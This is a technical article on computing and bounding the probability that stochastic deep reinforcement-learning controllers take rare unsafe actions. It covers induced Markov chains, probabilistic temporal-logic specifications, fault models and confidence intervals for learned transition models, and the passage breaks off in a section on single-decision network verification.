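# Verifying stochastic deep reinforcement-learning policies for rare unsafe actions

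## Stochastic policies and why checking their most likely action is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward for the result. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions. Researchers have applied the method to robots, cars, energy systems and medical treatment, where a wrong action can hurt someone.

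Many deep reinforcement-learning policies output a probability for each action, and the software then draws one at random. Such a policy can behave well in nearly every run but, on rare occasions, draw an action that causes a crash. Verifying the policy means computing the probability of such a crash, or proving an upper bound on it, before anyone relies on the policy.

### The model and the network

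The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. OpenAI's online introduction, *Part 1*, lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, and a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state is a complete description of the world, but the agent may receive only a partial observation, such as a camera image in which a van hides a cyclist.

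A policy is the agent's rule for acting. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution $\pi(a|s)$, from which the software draws the action afresh at every decision. The probability of a whole run $\tau$ of $T$ decisions is then a product:

$$\Pr(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\cdot\pi(a_0|s_0)\,P(s_1|s_0,a_0)\cdot\pi(a_1|s_1)\,P(s_2|s_1,a_1)\cdots\pi(a_{T-1}|s_{T-1})\,P(s_T|s_{T-1},a_{T-1})$$

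At each step, both the policy's choice of action and the environment's response are random. A run that contains an improbable action has a small but nonzero probability.

When the actions form a finite list, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores $z_a$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

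An exponential is always positive, so softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Training can only lower the logit of a bad action relative to the others. With two actions, a gap of about 6.9 between the logits gives the bad action a probability of one in a thousand, and a gap of about 13.8 gives it a probability of one in a million.

Policies for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, are usually Gaussian. The network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$, and the software adds noise to give $a=\mu(s)+\sigma(s)\,z$, where $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the mean is straight ahead, $\sigma$ is 2 degrees, and any angle more than 8 degrees to either side is dangerous. The policy then samples a dangerous angle about once in 16,000 decisions, or about once every 13 minutes at 20 decisions a second. In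 OpenAI's implementations of several common algorithms, $\sigma$ does not depend on the state, so the policy adds as much noise near a cliff edge as on open ground.

Every stochastic policy has a corresponding deterministic policy, the most-likely-action policy, which always takes the action with the highest probability (for a Gaussian, the mean). This policy is simpler to run and far simpler to analyse, but it is not the same policy as the stochastic one.

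### Why policies are random at all

A fully observable MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. Policies are stochastic mainly because of how they are trained. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest learns nothing about the others, so it has to explore. The widely used policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly and have no labelled correct action to imitate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that their training signal is the long-term return that the sampled actions produce.

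One could switch the noise off once training ends and deploy the deterministic policy that always takes the most likely action. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) describe this as common practice and explain that stochastic controllers typically fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability standards of driving, industrial plants and robotics. Verifying the deterministic policy that will be deployed avoids much of the difficulty described here. However, the performance measured in training may not carry over, because training optimised the noisy policy. According to Montenegro and colleagues' analysis, using little noise keeps the training objective close to the deterministic policy's performance, but learning slows down and can get stuck in a poor solution.

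Randomness can also be useful after training, most clearly under partial observability. If two positions look identical to the agent's sensors but call for opposite moves, a deterministic policy without memory is wrong in one of them every time. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives a navigation example in which every such policy fails and the agent does best to choose at random between east and west. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) describes a toy problem with three states, two actions and an agent that cannot tell the states apart. The best fixed policy there takes action 1 with a probability of about 0.39 and action 0 otherwise. Always taking its most likely action, action 0, scores worse.

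Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add adversaries and conflicting objectives as reasons to use stochastic policies. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, which is why game theorists recommend mixed strategies. When two goals conflict, choosing among actions with the right probabilities can achieve a compromise that no single action offers.

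### Unsafe actions, failure states and what a check can establish

An unsafe action is one that the specification forbids in the current state, such as driving forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A failure state is one the system must not reach, such as a collision. Either can occur without the other. A car may overtake on a blind bend, which is unsafe, without hitting anything. It may also drift into a barrier through many small steering commands, each of which the specification allows. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) similarly notes that a policy robust to disturbance at every single step can still violate safety as its errors compound over a long run.

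Testing, falsification and verification can all find such failures, but they support different conclusions. Testing runs the controller and records what happens. Falsification searches for a single failing run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes the system break its specification. If the search finds nothing, confidence grows with the amount of searching, but this does not prove that no failing run exists. Verification aims for proof. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines it as either guaranteeing a property over an infinite set of inputs or producing a counterexample. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) makes a similar division, treating falsification and the estimation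 of failure probabilities as sampling-based methods and covering formal methods in a separate part.

Stochastic policies complicate this scheme a little. Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so almost any policy has a failing run in any environment where a bad enough sequence of actions leads to disaster. A falsifier that can choose the policy's random draws will find one. This finding is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't distinguish a controller that crashes every hour from one that crashes once in a billion years. It is more useful to ask how likely failure is. Bacci and Parker fix a horizon of $k$ steps and a threshold, then check that from every permitted start state, the probability of reaching a failure state within $k$ steps is at most the threshold.

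### The induced Markov chain

To answer that question one combines the policy and the environment into a single random process. An MDP by itself does not determine any probability of failure, because it leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fills in that choice, only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain, and Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write its transition probabilities as a weighted sum:

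$$P_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)$$

Take a car with two states, *driving* and *crashed*, and two actions, *follow* and *overtake*. Following the vehicle ahead never causes a crash. Overtaking causes one with probability 0.1. The policy follows with probability 0.999 and overtakes with probability 0.001. From *driving*, the chain therefore moves to *crashed* with probability

$$0.999\times 0+0.001\times 0.1=0.0001$$

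and stays in *driving* with probability 0.9999. From *crashed* it never leaves. These numbers are the whole chain, and everything one might ask about the car's safety over any horizon follows from them.

Chains used in practice are larger but have the same structure. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of policies for maintaining a network of bridges, describes the induced chain as a full account of a policy's observable behaviour, including every state visited and the probability of every outcome. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) builds such a chain for policies that choose treatments in intensive care. An analyst can then query all the courses of treatment a policy can lead to, including bad ones that an average score would hide.

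### How small chances accumulate

A chance of one in ten thousand sounds tolerable until one counts the decisions. If each decision independently carries a probability $p$ of failure, the car survives $T$ decisions with probability $(1-p)^T$, and the failure probability is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

With $p=0.0001$ and $T=1{,}000$, this probability is about 9.5%. Over 10,000 decisions, it is 63%. Cutting $p$ to one in a million lowers the probability over 10,000 decisions to 1%, but a controller that acts 20 times a second makes that many decisions in under nine minutes.

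Short tests can easily miss failures this rare. If an engineer runs the car for 20 episodes of 1,000 decisions each, the probability that all 20 end without a crash is $0.905^{20}$, or about 13.5%, even though the controller crashes in almost one episode out of ten. Detecting rarer failures takes many more runs.

The formula assumes that every decision carries the same risk, whatever happened before. This holds for the two-state car because it has only one state in which it is still driving. In real control, each action changes the state in which the next decision is made, so the risk varies between decisions even if the noise is drawn independently at every step, as in the standard noise model defined by Montenegro and colleagues. Landers and Doryab count this effect of actions on later decisions among the features that distinguish verifying a policy from verifying an image classifier, which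 handles each picture separately.

Adding a third state shows the effect. Suppose an odd action, with probability 0.001 per decision, puts the car *too close* to the vehicle ahead, where each decision ends in a crash with probability 0.1. If the car otherwise drops back at once, the failure probability over 1,000 decisions is again about 9.5%. If it instead drops back with probability only 0.3 per decision and otherwise stays too close, the failure probability rises to about 22%, even though ordinary driving and the crash probability of each decision are unchanged. The increase comes entirely from how the policy behaves in a state that the car enters about once in a thousand decisions, and for which training and testing have both produced little data.

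Dependence between steps can be even stronger. Montenegro and colleagues also treat a scheme that perturbs the network's parameters once, at the start of a run, and then acts deterministically. An agent deployed this way would keep an unlucky perturbation for the entire run, so multiplying per-step survival probabilities would be a poor way to estimate its risk.

The formula $1-(1-p)^T$ still gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within $T$ decisions, without assuming independence, if $p$ is the largest chance of failing at the next decision from any state the system can be in before it fails. For the three-state car, however, that largest chance is 0.1, so the bound over 1,000 decisions is practically 100%.

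### Two opposite errors

One way to avoid dealing with the policy's probabilities is to replace the policy with its most likely action in each state. In the two-state example, the car then always follows, so its failure probability is exactly zero over any horizon. No test or proof about this simplified car would reveal a crash, but the car that samples its actions from the original policy fails in 9.5% of runs.

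This error is easy to make because many tools for verifying neural networks check which output is largest. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the property to prove is that the score for *left* or *right* exceeds the score for *forward*. This property is appropriate for a controller that always takes the top-scoring action. However, a stochastic policy with probabilities of 0.41 for *left*, 0.40 for *forward* and 0.19 for *right* also satisfies it, and that policy drives toward the obstacle 40% of the time.

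The opposite shortcut is to keep every action that has a positive probability, ignore the probabilities, and assume the worst choice each time. The car then overtakes at every decision, and over 1,000 decisions it almost certainly crashes. The resulting crash probability is a sound upper bound on the true one. But the bound would be the same for every softmax policy, however well trained, because softmax gives every action a positive probability. Gross and Spieker remark that this kind of analysis verifies the environment and not the policy.

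Both errors occur in their experiments with trained agents. In a version of the game Crazy Climber, the most-likely-action check gave a collision probability of 0 when the sampled policy's was 1. In a grid world with moving obstacles, ignoring the policy gave a collision probability of 1 within 100 steps when the true figure was 0.84. The most-likely-action check also gave 0.84 there, so it can be correct, but its result alone doesn't show whether it is.

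### The state of the field

Research on verifying deep reinforcement learning grew out of neural-network verification and mostly kept that field's focus on single, deterministic outputs. Landers and Doryab's survey groups the methods they found into four families and covers randomness in a separate chapter. That chapter draws on two works by Bacci and Parker, one on deterministic policies whose commands sometimes fail to execute and a 2022 paper on policies that are themselves stochastic. The survey also explains that long horizons require much more computation because verifying $t$ consecutive decisions of a network with $n$ nodes is effectively like verifying one network with $t\cdot n$ nodes, which raises the worst-case complexity from $2^n$ to $2^{t\cdot n}$.

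Three years later, in July 2026, Marzari and colleagues published a table of methods in which all but three entries still analysed one decision at a time. They note that no standard benchmarks exist for analysis over several steps, and they list long horizons and rare events among the open challenges. They write that many safety-critical failures come from low-probability events over long horizons, and that worst-case methods either miss these events or greatly overstate them.

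## Defining the failure and modelling every source of randomness

Computing a meaningful failure probability requires first defining which event counts as failure and modelling every source of randomness in the system. An error in either step carries over into the result.

### From "never" to "rarely enough"

The strictest specification is that the policy can never take an unsafe action. A softmax policy cannot meet it in any state where an unsafe action is available, because softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. Only software that removes unsafe actions before the policy samples can enforce the specification.

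A softmax policy can meet the weaker demand that the system reach a failure state within $k$ decisions with probability at most $p$. Engineers often write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probability of events over time. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, count it among the common choices and name PRISM and Storm as mature tools for this kind of analysis. In PCTL the requirement is

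$$\mathrm{P}_{\le p}\,[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le k}\ \mathit{fail}\,]$$

Here *fail* labels every failure state. F, for "finally", means that the run reaches a state with this label, and the superscript restricts that to the first $k$ decisions. The operator $\mathrm{P}_{\le p}$ requires the probability of such a run to be at most $p$. Setting $p=0$ gives the "never" specification again. To limit unsafe actions instead of failure states, one adds a flag to the state to record whether the last action was forbidden, and uses the flag as the label.

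The probability inside the brackets has a recursive definition, which Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use for their own controllers. Write $q_k(s)$ for the failure probability within $k$ decisions from state $s$, and $P_\pi$ for the transition probabilities of the induced Markov chain. Then

$$q_k(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure state}\\ 0 & \text{if it is not and } k=0\\ \sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,q_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

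For a car that crashes with probability 0.0001 at each decision, $q_1=0.0001$ and $q_2=0.0001+0.9999\times0.0001=0.00019999$.

### With and without a time limit

Without the bound $k$, the formula refers to failure at any time in the future. This is often useless for a controller that runs forever. The car above eventually crashes with probability 1, and so would a car that crashed once in a trillion decisions. The unbounded probability also depends on facts that no amount of testing can settle. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of ever seeing heads is 1 if the coin has any chance of heads and 0 if it has none, and we cannot distinguish these cases from a finite run of tails.

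Unbounded properties work better when runs come to an end. PCTL has an "until" operator for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.9999}\,[\,\neg\mathit{fail}\ \mathrm{U}\ \mathit{goal}\,]$$

The until formula requires the system to reach its goal without failing first, with probability at least 0.9999. If each decision completes the journey with probability 0.001 and causes a crash with probability $10^{-7}$, the car crashes before it arrives about once in 10,000 journeys, however long the journeys take. Requiring the car to reach its goal also rules out a policy that never leaves the parking space, which would satisfy almost any limit on crashes. Landers and Doryab distinguish safety properties, under which nothing bad happens, from liveness properties, under which something good eventually happens, and the until formula includes both.

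### The worst start and the average start

The failure probability depends on where the system starts. Suppose a delivery robot begins 99% of its runs in a depot, where its failure probability per run is one in a million, and 1% on a steep ramp, where it is one in a hundred. Its average failure probability is about one in 10,000, which meets a limit of one in 1,000 even though the probability on the ramp is ten times that limit.

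Bacci and Parker use the worst case, defined as the supremum of $q_k(s)$ over all permitted start states (the smallest number that no state's value exceeds). They also look for the set of start states whose failure probability is below the threshold. This set can be more useful to an operator than a single number because it shows where to allow a launch. An average is appropriate when the distribution of starts is known and the same people bear the risk from all of them, but it doesn't show the higher risk to someone who has to stand next to the ramp.

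### How small the limit has to be

Aviation has the best-known official figures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) bases the tolerable probability of a failure on its severity. Catastrophic failures, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability per flight hour on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less. The figure is $10^{-7}$ for hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and $10^{-5}$ for major ones. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator EASA also applies $10^{-9}$ to catastrophic failures of vertical take-off aircraft in its "Enhanced" category.

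These limits apply to hours, but a policy draws actions many times a second. At 10 decisions a second it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every unsafe action causes a failure, a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour leaves each decision with

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{36{,}000}\approx 2.8\times10^{-12}$$

The catastrophic limit leaves an allowance of $2.8\times10^{-14}$ for unsafe actions. If only one unsafe action in a hundred leads to failure, the allowance is a hundred times larger, but someone then has to justify the one-in-a-hundred figure.

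A softmax policy with two actions gives the unsafe action a probability of $2.8\times10^{-12}$ only if that action's logit is about 26.6 below the other's, and this must hold in every state where the action is unsafe. For a Gaussian steering policy that becomes dangerous more than 8 degrees to either side of its mean, keeping the probability that low requires a noise standard deviation of at most about 1.1 degrees, compared with 2 degrees in the earlier example.

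At probabilities this small, the random-number generator also needs checking. A sampler that compares the action probabilities with a single random number of 24 binary digits can only produce events whose probability is a multiple of about one in 17 million. It therefore draws an action with a nominal probability of $2.8\times10^{-12}$ either never or more than 20,000 times too often, depending on how the program handles rounding. Verification therefore needs to use the distribution that the deployed software samples from.

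The FAA warns in its circular that a purely quantitative analysis is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is itself uncertain. It also requires that no single component failure be catastrophic, however improbable. An unlucky draw by a policy is not a component failure, so the rule does not literally cover it, but the same reasoning applies. If one bad draw can destroy the aircraft, safety depends entirely on a very small probability being correct. A design that fails only after several bad draws, or after a bad draw together with a failed backup, has some protection if that probability is wrong.

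### Why a limit on average cost is a weak substitute

Reinforcement-learning researchers often express safety as a limit on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost to each undesirable event, and training keeps the average total per run within a budget. If a run that reaches a failure state has a cost of 1 and any other run has a cost of 0, the average is exactly the failure probability, so the budget limits that probability directly. In practice, the cost usually mixes small and large harms. Suppose scraping a kerb has a cost of 1 and hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 1,000. A policy that scrapes a kerb on every run then has the same average cost, 1, as a policy that drives perfectly on 999 runs out of 1,000 and hits a pedestrian on the remaining run. A budget of 1 allows both policies.

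The average cost is also hard to measure when rare events dominate it. If the second policy is tested a hundred times, there is about a 90% chance that every run will have zero cost. Discounting also distorts the average by giving later costs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a collision at decision 500 has less than 1% of the weight of a collision at the start. Training methods that penalise the worst outcomes instead of the average reduce the problem, but the final check should still use the failure probability.

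### Chance, intervals and worst cases

Once the failure is defined, the model needs to include every source of randomness that can lead to it. Each source can be represented by a known distribution, which assigns exact probabilities; an interval, which gives only lower and upper limits on a probability; or a worst-case choice, which uses no probabilities and assumes the most harmful possibility.

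Whether to model a source of randomness with a single distribution or with intervals around its probabilities depends on the kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty about a fair coin's next toss is aleatory, which means it is part of the process and more data will not remove it. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, because it comes from ignorance and shrinks with data. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, ask manufacturers to aim to separate the two in their simulations. A distribution suits aleatory uncertainty when the probabilities are known. If they are not fully known, an interval around each one covers the remaining epistemic uncertainty.

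| Source | Example | Reasonable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action sampling | The policy draws *overtake* with probability 0.001 | Known distribution | The network outputs the probabilities |
| Dynamics | Wind, road grip | Interval | Engineers estimate the probabilities from limited data |
| Sensors | The camera misses a pedestrian | Interval for misses, worst case for small bounded errors | Miss rates come from tests, and a data sheet may give only a maximum error |
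| Actuator faults | The brakes ignore a command | Known distribution with good reliability records, otherwise an interval | Faults are rare, so records are often thin |
| Start state | Speed and position when the policy takes over | Worst case over the permitted starts | Operators choose the start, and their habits change |
| Other agents | A driver cuts in | Worst case within a stated set of behaviours | People react to the controller, so past frequencies may not hold |

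The restriction in the last row is necessary because if the model lets another driver do anything, that driver can ram the car, and every policy fails.

For a stochastic policy, a worst-case analysis must also specify whether the opponent sees the random draw, a question that hardly arises for deterministic policies. Suppose a robot and a cyclist meet head-on and each swerves to one side or the other, with the robot picking its side at random with equal probability. The worst-case collision probability is 0.5 if the cyclist commits before the robot's draw, and 1 if the cyclist can respond to it. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, use the standard definition, in which an imagined opponent called nature picks the transition probabilities after learning the action. This is right for road grip, which acts on whatever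 the car does. For a cyclist who moves at the same moment as the robot, the definition still gives a sound bound, but it ignores the benefit of being unpredictable.

### From the chosen action to the executed one

Because of actuator faults, a machine may not carry out the action its policy selects. Bacci and Parker's verification algorithm, MOSAIC, represents this with a controller fault model, a function $f$ that maps the chosen action to a probability distribution over the sequences of actions the machine may execute within one time step. If action $a$ fails to execute with probability $p$, then $f(a)$ assigns probability $p$ to the empty sequence and $1-p$ to the sequence $a$. If $a$ is instead "sticky" and executes twice with probability $p$, then $f(a)$ assigns probability $p$ to $aa$ and $1-p$ to $a$.

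MOSAIC assumes a deterministic policy $\pi$ and a deterministic environment $E$, where $E(s,w)$ is the state that results from executing the sequence $w$ in state $s$. All the randomness during a run therefore comes from faults, and the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum over the sequences that lead there:

$$P(s,s')=\sum_{w:\,E(s,w)=s'} f(\pi(s))(w)$$

Under this definition, an empty sequence leaves the state unchanged. That would understate the danger for a moving car, which keeps rolling when its brakes fail to respond to a command. We can model this within the same definition by adding a *coast* action and making $f(\mathit{brake})$ return *coast* with the probability of a fault.

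Extending the formula to a stochastic policy with imperfect sensors and random dynamics takes one more sum for each source. Let $O(o|s)$ be the probability that the sensors report $o$ when the true state is $s$, and let $P(s'|s,w)$ be the probability that executing $w$ in $s$ leads to $s'$. Then

$$P_\pi(s,s')=\sum_o O(o|s)\sum_a \pi(a|o)\sum_w f(a)(w)\,P(s'|s,w)$$

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the road. The camera misses the pedestrian with probability 0.001, in which case the policy does not brake. When the camera does detect the pedestrian, the policy draws *brake* with probability 0.9999. The brakes ignore a command with probability 0.0005. The car then fails to brake with probability

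$$1-0.999\times0.9999\times0.9995\approx0.0016$$

Action sampling contributes about 0.0001 of the 0.0016, so further training that removed every bad draw would lower the figure to just 0.0015. A verifier who looked only at the policy's probabilities would report 0.0001 and miss most of the risk.

### Faults that come together

In MOSAIC's fault model, fault probabilities depend only on the chosen action, so a fault at one decision does not itself change the probability of a fault at the next. The combined formula above makes the same assumption about sensor errors. Real faults often persist, and a failure probability calculated under this assumption can then be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

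Suppose a collision requires three failed brake commands in a row, and a brake command fails with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, three given commands in a row all fail with probability $0.001^3=10^{-9}$. Now suppose that they come from a damp connector. Brake commands still fail 0.1% of the time overall, but after one failure the next command fails with probability 0.9. The probability of three failures in a row becomes

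$$0.001\times0.9\times0.9=0.00081$$

This is 810,000 times higher, although the overall failure rate is the same. The two cases look the same in a reliability record that contains only the overall rate, and in a test programme that resets the machine and dries the connector after every command.

The remedy is to include the cause in the state. The model gets a variable for whether the connector is damp or dry, and the probability of a fault depends on it. The next state then depends only on the current state and action again, so the recursion for $q_k$ remains valid. This makes the model larger, and the modeller must first identify the connector as a cause. The same applies to a camera blinded by low sun for several seconds, during which 50 consecutive images may all miss the same pedestrian.

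### Learning the intervals from data

For most physical systems nobody knows the transition probabilities exactly. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard way to learn them as an interval MDP, in which each probability is known only to lie within a range. One first counts how often each action was tried in each state ($N$) and how often each next state followed ($x$). The fraction $x/N$ is the estimate. One then widens it into a confidence interval, commonly the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end $u$ is the probability at which a count of $x$ or lower would have a chance of only $\beta/2$:

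$$\frac{\beta}{2}=\sum_{\ell=0}^{x}\binom{N}{\ell}u^{\ell}(1-u)^{N-\ell}$$

The lower end is defined symmetrically, using a count of $x$ or higher. The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least $1-\beta$. If there are no trials of the action in that state, the interval is $[0,1]$.

A model contains thousands of such intervals, and all of them must be correct at once. By the union bound, if each is wrong with probability at most $\gamma$, then at least one of $n$ is wrong with probability at most $n\gamma$. For an overall confidence of $1-\delta$, Schnitzer and colleagues therefore divide $\delta$ by the number of combinations of state, action and next state. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides it only among the transitions whose outcome is uncertain, which leaves a larger share for each. The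 intervals widen much more slowly than the permitted error shrinks. For an outcome that never occurred in the data, making the permitted error 10,000 times smaller raises the upper limit only about 3.5 times.

The result combines two probabilities, as in "with confidence 95%, the failure probability is at most $10^{-7}$". The 95% refers to the data collection, which would produce a valid model at least 95 times out of 100, rather than to the controller's runs. Quoting only the $10^{-7}$ bound would hide the chance of up to 5% that the data collection produces an invalid model, which is much larger than $10^{-7}$.

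Only some ways of learning a model provide the first layer. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three methods. One produces a single best estimate for each probability, one produces "probably approximately correct" (PAC) intervals with a stated confidence, and one adjusts its intervals as data arrive. All three converge to the true probabilities as visits to every transition grow without limit, but only the PAC intervals have a guarantee for a finite amount of data.

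An interval that is valid for a sample size fixed in advance may not be valid if analysts stop sampling because the interval looks good. Yet they often collect data, compute the intervals, and repeat until the resulting bound is tight enough. Kueffner and colleagues point out that this amounts to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They found the error in most earlier work on learning MDPs in this way, where it invalidates the published correctness proofs. To fix it, they use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold at the same time however long sampling continues. Their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

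### Transitions that nobody has seen

Assigning probability zero to a transition that never appeared in the data is especially dangerous when failures are rare. The car in the earlier example follows the vehicle ahead with probability 0.999 and overtakes with probability 0.001. The policy's own probabilities are known, so only the environment needs testing. Testers can command the car to overtake rather than wait for the policy to do so. They try each action 1,000 times in a simulator and see 100 crashes while overtaking and none while following.

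Setting the crash probability of *follow* to zero and using the upper Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.120 for *overtake* gives a bound of about 11% on the failure probability over 1,000 decisions. The true value is 9.5%. But 1,000 tests of *follow* without a crash only support an upper limit of about 0.0037 per decision. Using this limit, with 95% confidence that both limits hold, raises the bound to 98%. The data are therefore compatible with a car that crashes on nearly every run, because the policy chooses *follow* 999 times out of 1,000 and even a small risk per decision accumulates. Increasing the tests of *follow* to 100,000 lowers the bound to about 14.5%. For this policy, *follow* needs most of the testing, although *overtake* looks more dangerous.

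An experiment by Nazeri and colleagues illustrates how much data is involved. They simulated a car in a maze-like parking area, which they divided into 144 regions of 9 cells each, and divided the steering and speed commands into 121 combinations. From 200 million random samples they learned an interval MDP with 8,199 transitions. They set the error probability of each interval to 0.05/10,000 so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. Spread evenly, the samples give each cell-command pair only about 1,275. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, a transition that never occurs in 1,275 samples still has an upper probability bound of about 1%.

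The published model has 827 actions and 145 possible next states (the 144 regions and everything outside them), which makes about 120,000 combinations, but it lists only 8,199 transitions. The simulated noise is Gaussian, so it can in principle carry the car anywhere. Unless the method accounts for the missing combinations in some other way, the model treats them as impossible, and the 95% does not cover that assumption. Leaving them out is tempting because including them would loosen the probability bounds. Each action would gain well over a hundred unseen next states, each with an allowance of about 1%.

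Assigning a transition probability zero requires a reason other than missing data, such as a physical limit. A car cannot move 100 metres in a tenth of a second, for example. Bahmani and colleagues describe a case in which the linear part of the dynamics is known, so the equations determine which transitions exist and the data determine only their probabilities. They call an interval MDP stable if every interval either excludes zero or contains only zero. In an unstable one, some transitions can have either zero or positive probability, so which states are connected depends on the probabilities chosen from the intervals. This complicates the analysis of requirements about events that must recur forever, although Schnitzer and colleagues note that it causes no difficulty for plain reachability properties such as "reaches a failure state". Bahmani and colleagues also remark that models learned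 during reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability. That is true only if every unobserved transition has probability zero, which is an assumption that a safety case has to justify.

The problem is worse for unlimited horizons. Kueffner and colleagues explain that a guarantee is then impossible in general unless one knows which transitions exist or has a lower bound on their probabilities. Otherwise, a transition too rare to appear in any realistic data set can still determine whether the system eventually fails.

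### When intervals are too cautious

Intervals are also conservative, because they allow behaviour that the real system cannot show. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which the next state falls into one of six regions. Each region's interval, taken separately, has a lower bound of zero. The model therefore allows the fifth and sixth regions to both have probability zero, although the real system lands in one of them with probability at least 1/5. Adding a lower bound on their combined probability removes this impossible behaviour, and the paper's methods do this for groups of regions in general.

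Results are similarly loose when probabilities share a cause but are treated as independent. Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives varies by location but always depends on the same two channel reliabilities. Separate intervals allow the same channel to be bad in one place and good in another. The method uses all the intervals to constrain the two unknown reliabilities and keeps only the values consistent with every interval, which gives substantially tighter results from the same data. Solving the resulting model exactly is NP-hard in general, so the method uses looser approximations that remain sound.

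Engineers who ignore a shared cause and multiply fault probabilities as if the faults were independent can understate the danger by a factor of a million. If they instead let each unknown probability vary separately, the bound is looser than necessary but still holds, because the set of possible models still contains the true one.

### When the model is not the system

Confidence intervals account for having too little data, but not for having data from the wrong system. If testers recorded every braking manoeuvre in summer, a million more summer recordings would narrow the intervals without showing how the vehicle brakes on ice. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), reports that the mismatch between a model fitted to data and the true dynamics remains difficult to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems. Methods that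 work directly from the data, without a fitted model, still need a basis for conclusions about situations that the data do not contain. According to the survey, they use statistical arguments, known structure in the system, or Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the behaviour can change between neighbouring states.

Someone must supply each of these assumptions. The method of Nazeri and colleagues, for example, needs an upper limit on how strongly the next position depends on the current one, which it uses to extend each sample to the rest of its cell. If the true system changes more sharply than this limit allows, as a car does when one wheel reaches a patch of ice, the intervals can be wrong no matter how many samples the method uses.

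The EU rules require manufacturers to compare their simulations with the real world and to describe parameters they cannot determine exactly by distributions or confidence intervals. Manufacturers must also add safety margins for the remaining uncertainty. Parameters for critical scenarios should cover reasonably foreseeable values, not only those already in databases, which applies the principle about unseen transitions to whole traffic situations. After approval, manufacturers report every year whether the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. For failures as rare as one in ten million hours, these reports will reveal gross errors in the model long before they can confirm the failure rate.

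## Checking single decisions across a region of states

The most mature tools for verifying neural networks examine one decision at a time, checking the network's output for every input in a region without modeling the environment. Their usual check is too weak for a stochastic policy, but the same techniques can bound the probability of an unsafe action.

### The standard query

To set up a query, an engineer chooses a region $X$ of inputs and a condition on the network's outputs. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a robot with an obstacle ahead, it might contain every lidar reading within a few centimetres of a typical one, to allow for sensor noise. The usual condition is that the safe action has the highest logit:

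$$z_{\text{safe}}(x)>z_a(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in X \text{ and every other action } a$$

A verifier tries to prove the condition for the whole region or to find an input that violates it. Marzari and colleagues explain in their survey that general-purpose neural-network verifiers can do this without a model of the environment.

For a stochastic policy, a proof only shows that the safe action is the most likely one. With two actions and a gap of $g$ between their logits, the policy draws the unsafe action with probability

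$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

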